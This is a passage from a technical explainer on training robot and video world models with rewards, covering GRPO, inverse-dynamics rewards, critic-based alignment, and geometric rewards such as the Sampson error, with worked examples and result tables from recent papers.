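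Suppose a robot's gripper closes just short of a bowl. The reference model gives 80 per cent probability to a false future in which the bowl rises with the gripper, and 20 per cent to the true one in which the bowl stays on the table. The reward is 1 for the true future and 0 for the false one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the odds of the true future by $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises its probability to 65 per cent. If the reference model had given the true future a probability of one in a thousand, the same reward would raise it only to 0.7 per cent, and a probability of zero would stay at zero.

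A smaller $\beta$ would raise the optimum further, at some risk to calibration. But in practice, the model must produce a prediction before training can reward it. A future with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 samples.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of the methods below approach this optimum with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm first developed for language models. The "policy" in the name is the world model's way of generating predictions, not the program that controls the robot. For each recorded situation, the model generates $G$ predictions, and each receives a reward $R_i$. The algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each prediction is than the rest of its group:

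$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

In a hypothetical example with four predictions of the next camera image, each prediction's reward is the negative of its image error. The mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.112.

| Prediction | Error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.10 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
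| D | 0.40 | −0.40 | −1.34 |

Training makes A and B more probable and C and D less probable. If all four errors were ten times larger, the advantages would be the same, so the algorithm reinforces the least wrong predictions even when every prediction is bad. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group affects training only through the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, a single correct prediction in a group of four has an advantage of +1.73, and the other three have −0.58 each.

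For a model that generates symbols one at a time, the training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)\right]$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of symbols in prediction $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of symbol $t$ under the current model divided by its probability when the model generated that prediction. The clip limits each update. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, raising the probability of a good symbol above 1.2 times its old value brings no further benefit.

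### Rewarding a match with the true next state

Wu and colleagues use GRPO in *RLVR-World*. They call their reward verifiable because a fixed rule computes it from the decoded prediction and the recorded next state, without a learned judge.

Their simplest test uses 31 text games. A state is a list of objects and their properties, such as a dirty dish, and the model must predict the state after an action, such as cleaning it. The researchers first fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 4,237 worked answers from a larger model. They then applied GRPO with one of two rewards. The binary reward is 1 only if the whole prediction is correct. The task-specific reward also gives partial credit, mostly for the properties that should change.

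| Accuracy on text games | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Binary reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Task-specific reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

Judging from the scores, nothing changed in about 59 per cent of the test cases, and these cases account for about 85 per cent of the overall gain from either reward. Part of the reason may be that the worked answers came only from cases with a change, so the fine-tuned model had little training in predicting no change. With either reward, the model invented changes much less often. But when an action did have an effect, the model still got the new state wrong two times out of three.

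The web-page test measures invented and missed changes separately. The model lists the items on a page that will change after a click or keystroke, and an item counts as correct only if it matches the true one exactly. Precision, the share of predicted changes that really occurred, rose from 49.0 to 72.8 per cent. Recall, the share of real changes that the model predicted, rose less, from 56 to about 64.5 per cent. The F1 score, which combines the two and served as the reward, rose from 49.9 to 65.1. The gain in precision is direct evidence of fewer false predictions, but the test set held only about 70 examples, and the researchers also used it to choose which version of the model to report. Web agents that planned with the improved model completed 14.3 per cent of their tasks, up from 12.1 per cent.

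For video, Wu and colleagues trained a small model (138 million parameters) on recordings of a robot working at a table. The reward was the negative sum of two errors, the average pixel difference and LPIPS, over all predicted frames. When the original model predicted seven frames ahead, 48.6 per cent of its videos showed repetition. The researchers think it learned this shortcut because about a fifth of the symbols in each frame match the previous frame. A video that shows the robot standing still after a command to move is a false prediction, although viewers may not mistake a blurred or frozen video for a real one.

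| Seven-frame prediction | Repetition rate | Squared error (×100) | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.6% | 0.659 | 23.1 | 14.8 |
| Original model, repetitive videos rejected | 0.0% | 0.593 | 23.3 | 14.4 |
| After reward training | 9.9% | 0.486 | 24.1 | 13.4 |

Rejecting repetitive videos reduced squared error a little over a third as much as reward training did, so reward training also improved the predictions in other ways. Reward training took only a few hundred steps, whereas 150,000 further steps of ordinary pretraining left LPIPS at 14.5.

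Two further experiments show the limits of these gains. The researchers trained five versions of the model, each on a different image metric, and each version generally did best on its own metric, so part of any gain is specific to the metric used as the reward. They also generated many predictions per situation and kept the one closest to the truth. A single prediction from the reward-trained model was better than the best of five from the original model, but with 100 predictions the original model did better. This fits the formula for the optimum. The reward makes good predictions more frequent, but the original model could already produce most of them, and training seems to have narrowed the range of predictions.

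### Recovering the action from the video

Comparing pixels works less well when the camera moves into new territory, where many different scenes would be equally reasonable. Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training*, compare actions instead. Their reward uses an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes in a video and infers the action behind each step. The world model generates a video from a first frame and a series of commands, the inverse model infers the commands $\hat a_i$ from the video, and the reward is the share of steps where they match the real ones:

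$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

This reward can be computed without a recording of the true future, but training the inverse model requires recordings, in this case 2,000 hours of Minecraft with known key presses and mouse movements.

Ye and colleagues tested the method and the pixel reward from *RLVR-World* on two Minecraft world models: MineWorld, which generates symbols, and NFD, which removes noise. Action F1 measures how well the inverse model can recover the commands from a video, and it is 0.87 on real videos.

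| World model and reward | Action F1 | FVD (lower is better) | PSNR (dB) | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld, no reward | 0.70 | 231 | 15.32 | 0.677 |
| MineWorld, pixel reward | 0.71 | 228 | 15.47 | 0.673 |
| MineWorld, inverse reward | 0.81 | 207 | 15.78 | 0.678 |
| NFD, no reward | 0.77 | 184 | 16.95 | 0.692 |
| NFD, pixel reward | 0.77 | 193 | 17.09 | 0.645 |
| NFD, inverse reward | 0.83 | 180 | 17.48 | 0.688 |

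The pixel reward made the videos darker. This is a clear case of reward hacking, since part of the training data is dark and a model can reduce its average pixel error by darkening everything. The pixel reward worked better in *RLVR-World*, possibly because a tabletop robot filmed against a familiar background leaves less to predict.

The rise in action F1 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same inverse model was used to compute both the reward and the score. PSNR, which compares each video with the recording and does not use the inverse model, rose by about half a decibel, meaning 10 to 12 per cent less squared error. People also preferred the new videos for action following, but they judged only ten videos per world model.

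The KL penalty did not always help. In the smallest MineWorld model, action F1 was 0.77 with the penalty and 0.69 without it, slightly below the untrained score of 0.70. In the 700-million-parameter model, action F1 was 0.73 with the penalty and 0.81 without it.

An inverse reward can check the visible effects that distinguish one command from another. If the camera turns left after a command to turn right, the inferred action doesn't match the command and the reward falls. These effects sometimes include changes to objects. When Ye and colleagues erased the cracks that an attack should leave in a tree trunk, the inverse model inferred the wrong action.

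The inverse model cannot verify details that the action does not determine. In the room with the red chair, a model that turns the camera correctly but adds a false doorway to the side wall could still earn the full reward. A gripper makes much the same movement whether or not it catches the bowl, so a video showing a false grasp may also be rewarded. Zhu notes that several actions can lead to similar outcomes, in which case the video may not reveal which action the model received. The inverse model is also least reliable in unusual situations, where, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out, world models most need dependable training signals.

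*EVA* (2026) uses an inverse model for a more limited check. It decodes robot movements from the generated video and penalises any that are jerky or exceed the robot's limits. The reward does not compare the decoded movements with a command, so a video of a smooth but wrong movement can score well.

### Why pixel losses miss contact

A gap of a few millimetres between gripper and bowl can decide whether a grasp succeeds, but it has little effect on an error averaged over all pixels. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, a gap covering 100 pixels is 0.15 per cent of the frame. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that further training on pixels reduced pixel error slowly, while the model's ability to tell successful action sequences from failed ones soon stopped improving.

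Timing adds to the problem because the fingers may hide the point of contact when the gripper closes, and only the later lift shows whether it holds the bowl. A generator that produces video in short chunks can therefore make each chunk look right even though the whole sequence is impossible, such as when an object jumps into the gripper before any contact. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) addresses part of this by applying rewards to the model's own multi-step rollouts, but the rewards are still image metrics computed frame by frame.

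*GroundedDream* replaces the fixed metric with a critic, a second network that learns to detect how the model's rollouts differ from recordings. The training data includes failures as well as successes, because the researchers ran a partly trained robot policy 2,500 times and used 2,000 of the runs for training. Each training step works as follows:

1. The world model, a version of *Cosmos 3*, receives the first frame of a recording and the recorded actions. It generates four chunks of 16 frames, 3.2 seconds in total, and starts each chunk from the last frame of its own previous one.
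2. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder converts the generated video and the recording into features, $\hat z$ and $z$. Liu and colleagues chose this encoder because its features reflect how a scene develops more than how it looks.
3. The critic $D$ receives the features of all four chunks together, along with the condition $c$, which consists of the first frame, the task and the actions. It learns to give recordings higher scores than generated videos.
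4. The world model learns to raise the critic's score for its own videos. An ordinary flow-matching loss, computed with the generated history as input, keeps the images sharp.

The critic estimates a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the generated features to make their distribution match the recorded one. Suppose the only feature were the final height of the bowl. If every recorded bowl ends at 0 centimetres and every generated bowl at 8, the distance is 8 centimetres. If half of the generated bowls end at 0, the distance is 4. The same distance is also the largest gap in average score that a critic can achieve if its score never changes faster than its input:

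$$W_1 = \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}[D(z)] - \mathbb{E}[D(\hat z)], \qquad \lvert D(z)-D(z')\rvert \le \lVert z-z'\rVert$$

Without this limit, the critic could increase the gap indefinitely by multiplying its scores. The researchers enforce it approximately, with a penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gp}}$ that keeps the critic's gradient close to length one. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \frac{1}{s}\big(\mathbb{E}[D(\hat z,c)] - \mathbb{E}[D(z,c)]\big) + \lambda_{\text{gp}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{gp}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} = -\frac{\lambda_W}{s}\,\mathbb{E}[D(\hat z,c)] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$$

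where $s$ adjusts for the number of features and the $\lambda$ terms are weights.

If a bowl sometimes slips to the left and sometimes to the right, matching distributions allows both outcomes. Minimising the squared difference between $\hat z$ and $z$ would be simpler, but it favours predicting an outcome in between, which never happens. Each recorded run shows only one outcome, so the critic has to learn what is possible by comparing many similar runs.

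The method uses a differentiable critic, so it can calculate from one video how each chunk should change. This differs from reinforcement learning with GRPO, which gives each video a single number and has to compare several videos to find out what to change. Instead of a KL penalty, the method uses the flow-matching loss to limit how much the model changes.

### Better images with worse ranking

Liu and colleagues tested the models on 500 simulated runs of bowl-placement tasks, 284 successful and 216 failed. Each model generated 12 seconds of video from the first frame and the recorded actions. A separate classifier scored how successful each video looked. AUROC measures how well these scores rank successful action sequences above failed ones. The researchers also tracked the target object and measured its average distance from its true position in the image. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)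 compares the statistics of individual generated and real frames.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) | AUROC | Object error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned model | 20.17 | 77.78 | 0.712 | 9.02 |
| Ctrl-World | 26.50 | 82.40 | 0.610 | 9.03 |
| Self Forcing, four chunks | 10.51 | 98.13 | 0.699 | 8.23 |
| *GroundedDream*, four chunks | 8.96 | 35.77 | 0.849 | 5.47 |

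**Self Forcing made single frames look much better but did not improve predictions of which actions succeed.** This method also trains a model on its own multi-chunk rollouts, but its target is a teacher model's output, not a recording of what the actions did. It almost halved FID, but its AUROC was between 0.685 and 0.702 at the three training lengths tested, slightly below the unaligned model's each time. It did locate objects slightly better.

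With *GroundedDream*, the chance that a failed sequence outranks a successful one fell from 28.8 to 15.1 per cent, and object error fell by 39 per cent. Removing or replacing parts of the method shows where the gains come from:

| Version | AUROC | Object error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.849 | 5.47 |
| Critic does not receive the actions | 0.835 | 6.98 |
| VideoMAE features instead of V-JEPA 2 | 0.834 | 7.56 |
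| Critic scores each chunk separately | 0.816 | 7.95 |
| Squared error on V-JEPA 2 features, no critic | 0.813 | 7.23 |
| Critic works on the generator's own image latents | 0.793 | 7.43 |
| No trajectory alignment | 0.791 | 8.06 |

The version without alignment still trains on the policy's successes and failures, and on its own rollouts. This training alone accounts for more than half of the gain in AUROC. Most of the gain in object location comes from alignment. Training on eight chunks instead of four did not further improve either measure.

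AUROC depends on the classifier, which is slightly biased. It was right on 93.6 per cent of real simulator videos, but it labelled 24 of 224 failures as successes. As a check without the classifier, people watched 60 pairs of videos and marked whether the gripper lifted the bowl and kept hold of it. On the harder of two tasks, the generated grasp matched the simulator in 23 of 30 cases, up from 20. When the simulator's grasp succeeded, the outcome of the carrying stage matched in 14 of 18 cases, up from 10. These small counts are the study's most direct measure of false events.

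Longer tasks remain difficult. Over 25.6 seconds, AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.665, which is still closer to chance than to a reliable ranking.

### Overestimated success

Robot developers want to use world models to estimate how often a policy will succeed before they run it on a robot. A model that shows failures as successes makes the estimate too high, especially for weak policies, which fail most. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the video generator Wan2.2 received an instruction describing a robot that tries and fails to lift a milk carton, but it generated a video of a clean lift.

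*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this bias with 240 action sequences from four policies. Before post-training, a line fitted to the estimates predicted a success rate of about 9 per cent for a policy that never succeeds, because the world model showed failed grasps as successful. Post-training on counterfactual actions cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

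Rewards on recorded outcomes don't always remove the bias. Wu and colleagues used their video models to evaluate four robot policies on opening and closing drawers, and the rewards mostly helped the models recognise real successes rather than remove false ones. For the fully trained policy, which closed real drawers 92.6 per cent of the time, the rewards raised the estimated success rate from 81.1 to 88.9 per cent. An untrained policy that never closed a real drawer still appeared to succeed in 18.9 per cent of the generated videos, down from 20.0 per cent.

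*GroundedDream* reduced false successes. In one test, Liu and colleagues kept the policy the same and moved the bowl, sometimes outside the range of positions in the training data. Each row of the table shows the policy's success rate over 25 starting positions.

| Task and bowl position | Simulator | Estimate before alignment | Estimate after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, familiar range | 68% | 60% | 64% |
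| Task 1, outside the range | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, familiar range | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, outside the range | 68% | 88% | 76% |

The result for Task 1 outside the range is the strongest sign that alignment can carry over to situations not in the recordings, although only the bowl's position changed. Some overestimation remains. For instance, the estimate of how often one policy turned on a simulated stove fell from 58 to 50 per cent, but the policy did so in 42 per cent of trials.

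A model can reduce false successes by predicting failure everywhere, so a lower estimate is not always a better prediction. Xu and colleagues showed this by labelling all of their altered demonstrations as failures, including 580 that had succeeded. The model's success estimates fell, but on new cases the gap between its ratings of successful and failing actions was only 0.103, compared with 0.282 when the labels were correct. A model can also predict the success rate accurately but be wrong about how a policy fails. In an example from *WorldFailBench* (2026), the same policy fails by dropping a cloth in one environment and by grasping the basket in the other.

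Training a policy inside a world model is a harder test, because the policy learns to exploit any action that the model wrongly shows as successful. Liu and colleagues ran 50 trials of each policy on each of four tasks, using a real two-armed robot. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 31 per cent of trials. Further training inside the unaligned world model raised this to 39 per cent, and training inside the aligned one raised it to 51 per cent. The largest gain, from 26 to 60 per cent, was in picking up a pen and placing it in a container. The aligned model's overall advantage over the unaligned one, 102 successes against 78 in 200 trials each, is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.016$).

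The critic appears to account for most of this advantage. On two simulated tasks, policies trained in the world model without the critic succeeded in 74 and 76 per cent of trials, only slightly more than the 72 and 74 per cent with the unaligned model. With the full method, they reached 88 and 100 per cent. The model without the critic ranked recorded actions clearly better than the unaligned one, as measured by AUROC, so better ranking may not help a policy that is learning new actions.

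### Scorers trained on recordings

X Square Robot's *WALL-SS* (2026) trains two networks to score videos. One learns to distinguish recordings paired with their own actions from recordings paired with shifted, reversed or unrelated actions. The other learns to distinguish continuous recordings from spliced or drifting ones. A GRPO-style algorithm then trains the world model on both scores, with a KL penalty and continued training on real recordings to discourage reward hacking.

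Reward training modestly improved action following, whose score rose by 0.026 to 0.290, and trajectory accuracy, whose score rose by 0.027 to 0.539. Image quality stayed about the same. The company then ran the same robot policies in the world model and on real robots, with 600 matched pairs of runs. Of the 332 runs that failed on real robots, 45 succeeded in the world model. This bias toward success was largest where objects touch, especially during insertion. The company made no such comparison for the model before reward training, so the effect of the rewards on false successes is unknown.

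### Actions without a recording

All of these rewards depend on recordings, either directly or through a network trained on them. A recording shows the outcome of only one sequence of actions. *WorldCycle* (2026) points out that other sequences usually have no known correct state to compare with, so a reward cannot directly penalise errors in their long-run outcomes.

Gaps in the recordings can also limit which tests are possible. Wu and colleagues dropped the picking tasks from their policy evaluation because the model too often showed successful grasps, even when the arm was some distance from the object. They attribute this to expert recordings that contain no failed grasps. Their reward could not correct the error, since a reward computed on successful grasps never penalises a model for predicting success. *WALL-SS* describes the same fault as a magnet-like grasp. To counter it, the company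 includes failed attempts and human corrections in its training data. In some cases, operators moved the robot back to just before an error and then did the task correctly, which gives the model two outcomes from nearly the same situation.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) found that models trained on expert data followed demonstrated actions better than other valid ones. When given those other actions, the models often generated the wrong movement or a broken image. The paper addresses this by training on a wider range of recorded actions, with a loss that compares how the predicted and real outcomes change when the action changes.

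Even broad recordings can become outdated when a policy learns inside the world model. *GroundedDream* keeps the world model fixed during this stage, while the policy changes and may reach states missing from the recorded runs. Liu and colleagues suggest alternating between collecting new runs and updating both the world model and the policy, but have not yet tested this.

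## Rewards computed from the geometry of the generated video

Developers can compute rewards for geometric consistency from the generated video alone, without a recording of the same actions, so they can use these rewards for places nobody has filmed. However, the reward can rise without the predictions becoming more accurate.

### The epipolar constraint and the Sampson error

When two cameras photograph the same spot on a chair leg, the matching point in the second image must lie on the epipolar line, which is how the first camera's line of sight to the spot appears in that image. If the spot appears at $\mathbf{x} = (u, v, 1)$ in the first image and at $\mathbf{x}' = (u', v', 1)$ in the second, the rule is

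$$\mathbf{x}'^{\top} F\, \mathbf{x} = 0$$

The 3-by-3 fundamental matrix $F$ depends only on the lenses and the movement between the two camera poses. The product $F\mathbf{x}$ describes the epipolar line.

Points in a generated video seldom obey the rule exactly. The Sampson error, which dates from 1982, measures the size of the violation in squared pixels:

$$S = \frac{(\mathbf{x}'^{\top} F \mathbf{x})^2}{\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} (\mathbf{x}'^{\top} F \mathbf{x}) \rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}'} (\mathbf{x}'^{\top} F \mathbf{x}) \rVert^2}$$

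The gradients in the denominator show how fast the bracketed quantity changes as either point moves, which converts the violation into an approximate distance.

For a camera that slides sideways without turning, a static point can move left or right in the image but must keep its height. In this case

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{x}'^{\top} F \mathbf{x} = v - v', \qquad S = \frac{(v - v')^2}{2}$$

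If the chair leg appears 3 pixels too low in the second frame, the error is 3²/2, or 4.5. This is the smallest total squared distance the two points must move to agree, with each moving 1.5 pixels.

The Sampson error does not measure mistakes along the epipolar line. If the focal length is 500 pixels and the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways, a point at depth $Z$ metres shifts by $500 \times 0.1 / Z$ pixels, which is 25 pixels at 2 metres and 20 pixels at 2.5 metres. If a chair is 2 metres away but the model shifts it by only 20 pixels, the model has placed it half a metre too far back. Its height in the image is still correct, so the Sampson error is 0.

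The error also doesn't measure whether the camera moved as commanded. A generated video has no known $F$, so a program has to estimate $F$ from the same matching points it then tests. A video in which the camera slides left after a command to slide right can therefore score perfectly.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training cannot backpropagate through the programs that match points and estimate $F$, because they are not differentiable. The raw error also depends on the scene. *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the error only to rank videos generated from the same prompt. It trains on these rankings with DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced for language models. DPO avoids GRPO's need for new samples from the current model at every update, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025)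 lists among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning.

DPO starts from the best distribution under a reward with a KL penalty, $p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model of preferences assumes that a judge prefers the video $x_w$ (the winner) to $x_l$ (the loser) with probability $\sigma(r(x_w) - r(x_l))$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Both videos come from the same prompt, so they share the same $Z$, and it cancels. DPO then puts the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ and makes the observed preferences as probable as possible:

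$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}\right)\right]$$

The reward has disappeared from the formula. Training needs only the pairs and the reference model.

A diffusion model can't easily compute $p_\theta(x)$, the probability it assigns to a video $x$, because many chains of denoising steps can produce the same video. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Diffusion-DPO uses Jensen's inequality to replace the loss over a whole chain with an upper bound that can be computed one step at a time. It then approximates the log-probability of each step using the model's error in estimating the noise.

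*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) adapts this to flow matching, where the network $u_\theta$ estimates the velocity $\epsilon - x$ from the noisy clip $x_\tau = (1-\tau)x + \tau\epsilon$. Write the squared error as $V_\theta = \lVert (\epsilon - x) - u_\theta(x_\tau, \tau) \rVert^2$, with a superscript for the winner or the loser. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta_\tau}{2}\Big[(V_\theta^{w} - V_{\text{ref}}^{w}) - (V_\theta^{l} - V_{\text{ref}}^{l})\Big]\right)\right]$$

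Suppose $\beta_\tau = 10$ and the reference model has an error of 1.0 on both videos. Before training, the loss is 0.69. If the error falls to 0.9 on the winner and rises to 1.1 on the loser, the loss falls to 0.31. But if the error rises to 1.1 on the winner and 1.5 on the loser, the loss falls further, to 0.13. The model can therefore lower the loss while getting worse at both videos, as long as its error rises more on the loser.

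The weight $\beta_\tau$ follows from the relation between noise and velocity. A velocity estimate $u$ implies the noise estimate $x_\tau + (1-\tau)u$, so the error in the noise is $(1-\tau)$ times the error in the velocity. Squaring gives $\beta_\tau = \beta(1-\tau)^2$. Kupyn and colleagues state this relation but print the weight as $\beta(1-\tau^2)$, which is 3 times as large at $\tau = 0.5$ and 19 times as large at $\tau = 0.9$. This may be only a misprint, but if the code uses the printed weight, very noisy clips count for much more than they would under the derived weight.

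### Training on the Sampson error

The method of Kupyn and colleagues, Epipolar-DPO, works as follows:

1. The video generator Wan2.1, in a version with 1.3 billion parameters, produces three videos for each prompt. The prompts describe static scenes with demanding camera movements.
2. SIFT, a hand-designed method, finds matching points between frames sampled at regular intervals. A second procedure, RANSAC, discards outliers while estimating $F$.
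3. The average Sampson error over consecutive sampled frames ranks the videos. The one with the lower error is the winner. The researchers drop near-static videos and pairs with similar scores.
4. DPO trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. With the adapter switched off, the network is the reference model.

The researchers made 24,000 groups of three videos from text prompts and 30,000 from prompts that also supply the first frame. The labels are fairly robust to errors in the matching points. Randomly shifting the points by 20 pixels left 98 per cent of the rankings unchanged, and shifting them by 60 pixels left 60 per cent unchanged. In a separate measurement, real videos of static scenes had a median error of 5.2, compared with 7.4 for winners and 18.9 for losers.

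The table compares the original and aligned models on held-out prompts. Dynamic degree measures the amount of movement.

| Measure | Text prompt, original | Text prompt, aligned | First frame given, original | First frame given, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampson error (lower is better) | 0.190 | 0.131 | 0.215 | 0.197 |
| PSNR of a 3D reconstruction (dB) | 22.32 | 23.13 | 21.08 | 20.99 |
| Dynamic degree | 0.751 | 0.710 | 0.378 | 0.343 |
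| Videos that people rated consistent | 54.1% | 71.8% | – | – |

The 31 per cent fall in Sampson error shows mainly that the training worked, because training used the same error to choose the preferred videos. The reconstruction test is more independent. It fits a 3D scene to 80 per cent of a video's frames and checks how well the scene reproduces the rest. The human ratings are the strongest evidence of a visible change, although the annotators were looking for artefacts and unstable motion and could not check the videos against a real place.

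The gains were smaller when the model was given the first frame, a setting closer to a world model's task. The Sampson error fell by 8 per cent. The PSNR of the reconstruction fell slightly, but its structural similarity to the video improved from 0.686 to 0.700 and its LPIPS improved from 0.408 to 0.377. Kupyn and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the first frame, which reduces the variety among the candidate videos.

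The Epipolar-DPO paper also tested ordinary fine-tuning on real footage of static scenes, which is perfectly consistent. On a general set of prompts, VideoReward, a vision-language model trained on human judgements of videos, scored the fine-tuned model above the original in 35 per cent of cases and Epipolar-DPO above the original in 58 per cent. The fine-tuned model had learned the narrow range of scenes and camera paths in its data.

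Fine-tuning on the winning videos avoids this problem because the generator made them. In a smaller experiment, it reached a Sampson error of 0.161, compared with 0.127 for DPO. Training only on winners gives the model no information about what was wrong with the losing videos.

### Reprojecting a whole scene

Two consecutive frames can agree even if the scene slowly changes over a long video. Parts of a picture can also freeze or lose their texture while the few remaining matches still satisfy the epipolar constraint. For these reasons Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VideoGPA*, require all frames to fit one reconstruction. They sample ten frames and use VGGT to estimate the depth and camera pose of each. These estimates place every pixel in 3D space as a coloured point. A renderer then draws the combined points from each camera position, and the score is the average difference between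 the drawings and the original frames:

$$E = \text{average of } (m_t + \lambda\,\ell_t) \text{ over the sampled frames } t$$

Here $m_t$ is the mean squared pixel error between drawing and frame, $\ell_t$ is their LPIPS, and $\lambda$ is a weight.

If a chair shifts by 25 pixels between two frames and then moves as if it were farther away, the combined points contain two chairs or a smeared one, and the score gets worse. The score does not penalize a chair that stays at the same wrong depth throughout.

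In *VideoGPA*, Du and colleagues applied DPO to about 2,500 pairs of videos from the generator CogVideoX. This reduced the Sampson error from 0.585 to 0.539 when the model was given a first frame, and from 0.584 to 0.548 when it was given a text prompt. Epipolar-DPO, trained on the same candidate videos, had errors of 0.545 and 0.579. In a blind study, 25 people chose the best of four videos made from the same prompt. *VideoGPA* received 53.5 per cent of the votes and Epipolar-DPO 22.4 per cent.

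Geometry probably doesn't explain all of this preference. When the model was given the first frame, the reprojection score hardly changed, from 0.485 to 0.483, and the PSNR between the frames and the images redrawn from the point cloud fell by 1.6 dB. Over the same training, a measure of image sharpness rose from 300 to 839. People may have voted partly for sharper images, which are also harder to redraw from a point cloud.

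The size of the geometric gain is also uncertain. A version trained for 1,000 steps scored 0.445, much better than the final model's 0.483 after 10,000 steps (lower is better), but another comparison in the same paper found almost no difference between the two. To avoid circular evaluation, the researchers computed the scores with Depth Anything 3 instead of VGGT. However, they report that these two 3D foundation models gave the same winner in every one of more than 3,000 groups, so the second model adds little independent evidence. DUSt3R, an older model, gave the same winner in 81 per cent of cases.

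Kupyn and colleagues made a similar comparison on 5,000 examples and found the two kinds of reward nearly equal. Training on VGGT's reprojection error gave a Sampson error of 0.105, and training on the Sampson error gave 0.098. The advantage of whole-scene scoring may therefore depend on the generator and the test.

### Measuring geometry without decoding the video

Video generators work on latents, so computing a reward from finished frames requires decoding every sample. *VGGRPO* (An, Kupyn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by training a small network to connect the latents directly to a middle layer of a 3D foundation model. In the paper's test, this cut the time needed to compute the reward by 24.5 per cent. The speedup matters because the method uses GRPO, with 64 new videos for each prompt.

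One of the reward's two parts compares depths. The method projects the reconstructed scene into each view, measures the gap between the projected depth and the depth estimated for that view, and averages the gap over the three worst views. The 3D foundation model, Any4D, also estimates which points are moving, and the method excludes them. The reward can therefore be used for scenes with people or vehicles, where the epipolar constraint fails.

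The other part rewards smooth camera movement. If $v_i$ is the camera's step from one frame to the next and $a_i$ is the change from the previous step, the error is

$$e = \text{average of } \frac{\lVert a_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert + \lVert v_{i-1} \rVert}$$

and the reward is $1/(1+e)$, with a matching term for rotation. A camera that reverses direction at every step has an error of 1 and a reward of 0.5. A camera at constant speed gets the full reward of 1, whether the speed is high or almost zero.

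An and colleagues compared several methods on the same generator, Wan2.2 with 5 billion parameters. The win rates show how often VideoReward scored a method's video above the original model's on scenes with moving objects.

| Model | Sampson error, static scenes | Win rate, visual quality | Win rate, motion quality | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.142 | – | – | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned on real video | 0.129 | 33.0% | 51.0% | 0.903 |
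| Epipolar-DPO | 0.101 | 38.0% | 54.5% | 0.760 |
| *VideoGPA* | 0.098 | 40.0% | 54.0% | 0.765 |
| *VGGRPO* | 0.093 | 56.5% | 66.0% | 0.842 |

The three geometric rewards give similar results on static scenes, and with a smaller generator Epipolar-DPO had the lowest error, at 0.098 against 0.102 for *VGGRPO*. The results differ clearly on scenes with moving objects, where both methods that assume a static world made the picture look worse more often than better. *VGGRPO* differs from them in both its optimisation and its reward, so the table doesn't show which produced the gain.

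### Adding the commanded camera path

None of these rewards compares the camera's movement with a command. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *World-R1*, include this comparison. Their training set consists of about 3,000 written prompts, such as an instruction to orbit a rock formation, and contains no video. A program converts the words into a camera path and shifts the generator's starting noise to match it. Depth Anything 3 then turns each generated video into a 3D scene made of small translucent blobs, called Gaussian splats, and estimates the path that the camera actually took. The reward adds four scores:

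- the similarity between the video and the scene drawn from the estimated path
- the agreement between the estimated path and the commanded one
- a vision-language model's rating of the scene from a new viewpoint, which can reveal that a building is only a flat façade
- the output of a network trained to predict which images people like

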